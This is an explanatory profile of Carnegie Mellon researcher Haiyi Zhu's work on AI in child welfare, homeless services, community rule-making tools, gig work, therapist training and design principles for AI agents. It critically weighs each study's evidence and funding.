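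Frank also filed a complaint with the US Justice Department in October 2022, on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The Associated Press reported in *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) that federal civil rights lawyers were examining whether the AFST discriminated against families with disabilities, and that the county said it had not heard from the department. The outcome is unclear. Neither of the Allegheny studies had measured disability discrimination, which is one practical reason to ask families what worries them before choosing what to test.

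Zhu's group took that approach with homeless services. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues sought the views of unhoused people as well as staff in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, which won a best paper award at CHI in 2023. Another paper from that year, led by Amanda Coston and Anna Kawakami, treated when an agency is justified in using such an algorithm as a question of validity, meaning whether the algorithm measures what it is supposed to measure. Predicting removal instead of harm is a validity problem, and helping workers use the tool better cannot solve it.

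Consultation can't do much if an agency has already committed to building the system. Zhu's value-sensitive algorithm design brings in stakeholders when design begins. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), which Kawakami, Coston, Zhu, Hoda Heidari and Holstein developed with the kinds of people who would use it, is for an earlier stage, when public agencies and other stakeholders need to discuss whether to build the tool at all.

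*AI failure loops in devalued work* (2026), by Kawakami, Jordan Taylor, Sarah Fox, Zhu and Holstein, examines why AI projects go wrong in occupations that society undervalues. According to the subtitle in Zhu's publication list, two errors occur together: "overconfidence in AI and underconfidence in worker expertise". Allegheny County partly fits that description. It left decisions to its workers, and their judgement made the racial gap much smaller than the scores alone would have produced. But by Noel's account, the county had asked them for little help in designing the tool.

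## What do her group and her public statements focus on now?

Much of Zhu's recent work involves building new systems, whereas the Allegheny studies examined one that an agency had already adopted. On her website, Zhu describes herself as both an AI designer who uses ideas from social science to build applications and a social scientist who studies how people behave around AI, including why some refuse to use it.

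She counts the child welfare and homeless-services studies as part of the second role. A newer example is a 2026 paper on queer artists who resist generative AI because they don't want their work fed into it. The paper won an honourable mention at CSCW, a leading conference on collaborative computing.

### Her post, group and funding

Zhu has had tenure since July 2025. She directs Carnegie Mellon's undergraduate HCI programme and its Social AI Group, and is on sabbatical at Aalborg University in Denmark from August to December 2026. She was general chair of the Human-Agent Interaction 2026 conference, held in Japan in November. She held the Daniel P. Siewiorek Professorship from 2020 to 2025, though some biographies, including the Federation of American Scientists' *Haiyi Zhu*, still list it.

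She supervises three doctoral students: Tzu-Sheng Kuo (with Kenneth Holstein), Seyun Kim (with Motahhare Eslami) and Angela Chen. According to Zhu's CV, her eight graduates went to these places:

- Universities: Anna Fang is on the faculty at Melbourne, Logan Stapleton is at Vassar College, Jane Hsieh is a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, and Jordan Taylor is one at Michigan.
- Government: Anna Kawakami is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
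- Companies: Zheng Yao is at Google, Hao-Fei Cheng at Amazon and Bowen Yu at Facebook.

Zhu counts 15 paper awards and honourable mentions. Ten date from 2020 or later, and four of those are best paper awards.

Her CV lists $12.8 million in grants and contracts, including projects that colleagues lead. Almost half comes from one $6 million award from Teleperformance for a research centre on AI and human work, which runs from January 2026 to January 2029. Robert Kraut, her former doctoral adviser, directs the centre and Zhu is co-director. Teleperformance, based in Paris, is the world's largest outsourcing company, according to Fortune (2025), and start-ups selling "AI employees" threaten its business of handling customer service and office work for other firms. It therefore has a commercial interest in how companies divide work between people and AI, which is relevant when judging the centre's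 publications on that subject.

Her largest public grant, $2.04 million from the National Science Foundation for research on gig workers, ended in September 2025. A $1.18 million grant from the National Institute of Mental Health runs until May 2028.

### Rules and bots that communities design

People can agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about what it should mean in a particular case. Kuo, who also led Wikibench, has built two systems with Zhu and Holstein that use concrete cases to reveal such disagreements.

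The first is for writing rules. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a member who doubts a rule writes down a specific situation and labels it as allowed or not allowed under the current wording. Members then vote on whether the community ought to allow it, whatever the rule says. If the label and the majority vote differ, an alert suggests changing the wording. If most voters are unsure, no alert appears, because the group needs to discuss the case before anyone rewrites the rule. Members can therefore tell a badly worded rule from a disagreement among themselves.

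The team tested PolicyCraft for three days in two university courses, where students wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework. The team randomly assigned half of each class to PolicyCraft and the other half to a basic version, in which students could write, edit and discuss rules but had no tools for handling cases. A rule had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group.

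| | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 1, basic version | Class 2, PolicyCraft | Class 2, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules written | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Entropy measures how divided the votes on a rule were:

$$H = -u \log_2 u - (1-u) \log_2 (1-u)$$

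where $u$ is the fraction of votes in favour of the rule. Entropy is 0 when everybody votes the same way and 1 when the group splits evenly. By this measure, students using PolicyCraft agreed more in both classes.

The percentages overstate the difference between the two halves of the second class. Both halves produced about the same number of popular rules, eight and seven, but the students with the basic version also wrote twelve that failed, compared with three from the PolicyCraft users. In the first class, PolicyCraft users produced twice as many popular rules as the others.

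The students' accounts suggest why. PolicyCraft users found it easier to understand why others disagreed, and 32% of the rules they wrote or edited responded to a case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups. But the 68 students were in only four groups and influenced others in their group, so they provide less evidence than 68 independent tests would. The basic version also lacked PolicyCraft's AI writing assistants, which may have contributed to the difference.

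Students from outside the courses rated the popular rules from both systems without knowing which system had produced them, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer, while others found them too detailed to keep track of. Of the two instructors, both co-authors of the study, one thought the PolicyCraft rules were much better and the other could not choose. Kuo and colleagues reply that the PolicyCraft rules had more support from the people who would live under them. That support is an advantage for a community that governs itself, although popular rules can still be bad.

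The second system applies the same approach to AI. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) lets members of Discord servers, which are online group-chat communities, design a shared bot in plain English. Each task describes when the bot should respond and what it should do. One group of friends had the bot answer angry messages like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. Participants can propose or edit tasks, and by default a task needs three upvotes before anyone can deploy it.

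PolicyCraft relies on members to supply most of the hard cases, but Botender generates them in four steps:

1. A language model searches the bot's instructions for phrases that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwelcome effects on the community.
2. It writes a message that should expose the problem, and the bot replies.
3. Another call to the model checks whether the reply really shows the problem.
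4. A final call selects five cases for members to judge.

In an online test, 90 people each compared five of these cases with five ordinary test cases for the same bot, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. When they rated cases individually on that question, Botender's cases averaged 4.1 and the ordinary ones 3.5, a difference the team calls small.

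Then 31 people on six servers used Botender for five days. They made 137 proposals, deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 cases. Botender had generated 95% of the saved cases. Participants said 59% of their edits addressed specific cases and 37% general issues. One group hesitated to approve a joke "gaslighting" task after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. All but one participant wanted to keep using Botender.

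The study required some of this activity. Participants received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and the software would not save an edit until its author had voted on a case. The study also had no comparison group. Only six of the largest server's 429 members took part, and administrators control who can help design the bot. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that software can hardly overcome a community's existing hierarchy. The trial shows that a few willing members can shape a bot together, but a large and divided community would be a much harder test.

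### Gig workers and trainee therapists

Gig platforms often withhold basic information from workers about their own work, which gives the platforms power over them. To address this, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* that workers pool their own data, and explored the idea with 11 policy experts and 14 gig workers.

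In *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then built a system for sharing such data and tried it with workers in a field study. The workers wanted more features and more kinds of data, and the team concluded that data-sharing tools could complement existing ways of supporting workers and influencing policy. This suggests that workers saw a use for the system, but it is not evidence that sharing data has raised pay or changed laws.

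The grant from the National Institute of Mental Health is for training people who give mental health support. Zhu leads the project with Kraut, Sherry Wu, Diyi Yang and Holly Swartz. Trainees practise on virtual patients and receive automated feedback, so they can make mistakes without hurting anyone. Zhu's group previously studied how volunteers learn to counsel people online and how software might help them respond to someone who is suicidal.

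Zhu co-authored *Adaptive-VP* (2025), a framework for training nurses in which a language model plays a patient who adapts to the conversation. A real patient may open up after a good question and withdraw after a clumsy one, and trainees cannot learn that difference from a patient with a fixed script. A newer paper applies the idea to psychotherapy and bases the patient's changes in behaviour on empirical evidence. In another paper, her team used language models to assess how therapists and clients interacted in 1,573 past sessions.

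Zhu asks people who want to discuss joining her group in 2027 to read these two psychotherapy papers first, which suggests that the subject has become central to the group's work. The most important test will be whether practicing with a virtual patient helps trainees treat real patients better.

### Principles for AI agents

The third paper on that reading list is about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with some independence to pursue a goal over several steps. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design and test how agents interact with people, as well as how well they complete tasks on their own, because agents influence people, adapt to them and sometimes fail them.

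They start from the premise that people use agents far less than the agents' abilities would allow. They note that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from about 20% to over 90% in eighteen months, yet project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that pass such tests. They infer that agents are underused partly because too little is known about how to design them for people. But maintainers may reject a change simply because the code is bad, and companies may limit their use of agents because of cost or security.

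Limited adoption is also a weaker premise for consumers than for workplaces. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily. CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent in a month and a half. But the case for studying the relationship does not depend on low adoption and, if anything, becomes more urgent as more people use agents.

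To find their principles, the team searched the ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing research, for papers since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. Of the 211 papers with full text, 106 remained after screening. The team identified 15 recurring themes, tried them out on existing agents and dropped one, leaving 14 principles:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
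| At the start | Set accurate expectations; match human likeness to the task; make clear what kind of relationship the agent offers |
| During use | Negotiate control; make intentions visible; use suitable social cues; limit unprompted interruptions |
| Over time | Adapt to the user; remember goals and values; prevent unhealthy dependency; behave consistently |
| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair; match the recovery to the failure; explain the mistake and acknowledge it |

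A title search of one database will miss relevant work, such as papers whose titles use "chatbot" or "assistant" instead. The support for the principles is also uneven. The consistency principle draws on experiments in which people coped better with predictable errors than with random ones. Shared repair rests mainly on a single study of conversational agents. The case for preventing dependency is mostly conceptual, though the team also cites a study that asked people to imagine future companions. Preventing dependency may well be the right goal, but the team cites little evidence on which design changes would achieve it.

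Three evaluators from the team then scored nine products against the principles, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), spending about an hour and a half on each product. ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, followed by Claude Chat at +0.64 and Claude Code at +0.43. The lowest were the companion service Character.ai at −0.36, the academic search tool Consensus at −0.31, the personal finance assistant Pine AI at −0.25 and the mental health agent Ash at −0.20. Across all nine products, preventing unhealthy dependency scored worst, at −1.22.

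Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least. They want developers to treat three of the principles as requirements: preventing dependency, making intentions visible and setting accurate expectations. But the evaluators judged products against their own team's principles, and each published score comes from one evaluator. The conclusion also depends on counting an academic search engine as high-stakes. A short inspection can reveal that a product lacks safeguards against dependency, but researchers would have to follow its users for months to find out whether they become dependent. The team calls the exercise an early demonstration, and the scores are more useful as a list of faults to investigate than as a ranking.

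The team answers three objections. One is that much of the evidence predates agents built on large language models. They reply that the principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, whatever the technology, and that more capable agents make the principles more necessary. This is convincing for the general need to set expectations and recover from errors, but less so for specific findings. For example, people who preferred predictable errors in a cooperative game may choose differently when an agent works alone for hours and rarely fails.

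Critics might also call the principles too vague to guide engineers. Zhu and colleagues agree that principles alone are insufficient, but say evaluators can use them to decide what to measure. For example, an evaluator could test shared control by checking whether a user can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent. This is their strongest answer because it turns a principle into a test that developers can pass or fail.

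The last objection is that human control will limit agents' autonomy and make them less efficient. The team replies that the right amount of autonomy depends on the task, and that when the stakes are high or the request is unclear, an agent is more useful if it can hand over control or ask for confirmation. They do not estimate how much time those confirmations would take.

### Her interviews

In her interview with CMU UXA, Zhu said it was very hard to describe how AI as a whole affects society, and that people should first ask what a particular system does in a particular setting. With AI for programmers, for example, she would look at its effects on the programmers and their companies before deciding how to design it. Several of the 14 principles fit this advice because they direct designers to adjust to the task or the user. The average scores fit it less well because they weight every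 applicable principle equally, whether the product is a companion or a coding tool.

Zhu told Pittsburgh Magazine that she is especially interested in how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people in high-stakes settings (*2024 40 Under 40 Honoree*, 2024). The magazine also says her team's child welfare findings prompted Oregon to stop using a similar tool, but it gives no source.

She is nonetheless "very optimistic" about AI, according to CMSWire's *AI Visionaries*, a sponsored article based on an interview she gave to Teleperformance. She expects AI to empower many people, particularly those whose experience others have undervalued, and thinks it can help train people to provide better service. But she said that if she lost a credit card abroad, she would rather deal with a human, because humans handle such complicated situations much better. That view suits Teleperformance, which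 sells human service supported by AI, but it is also consistent with her earlier research on what child welfare workers notice that is not reflected in a risk score.
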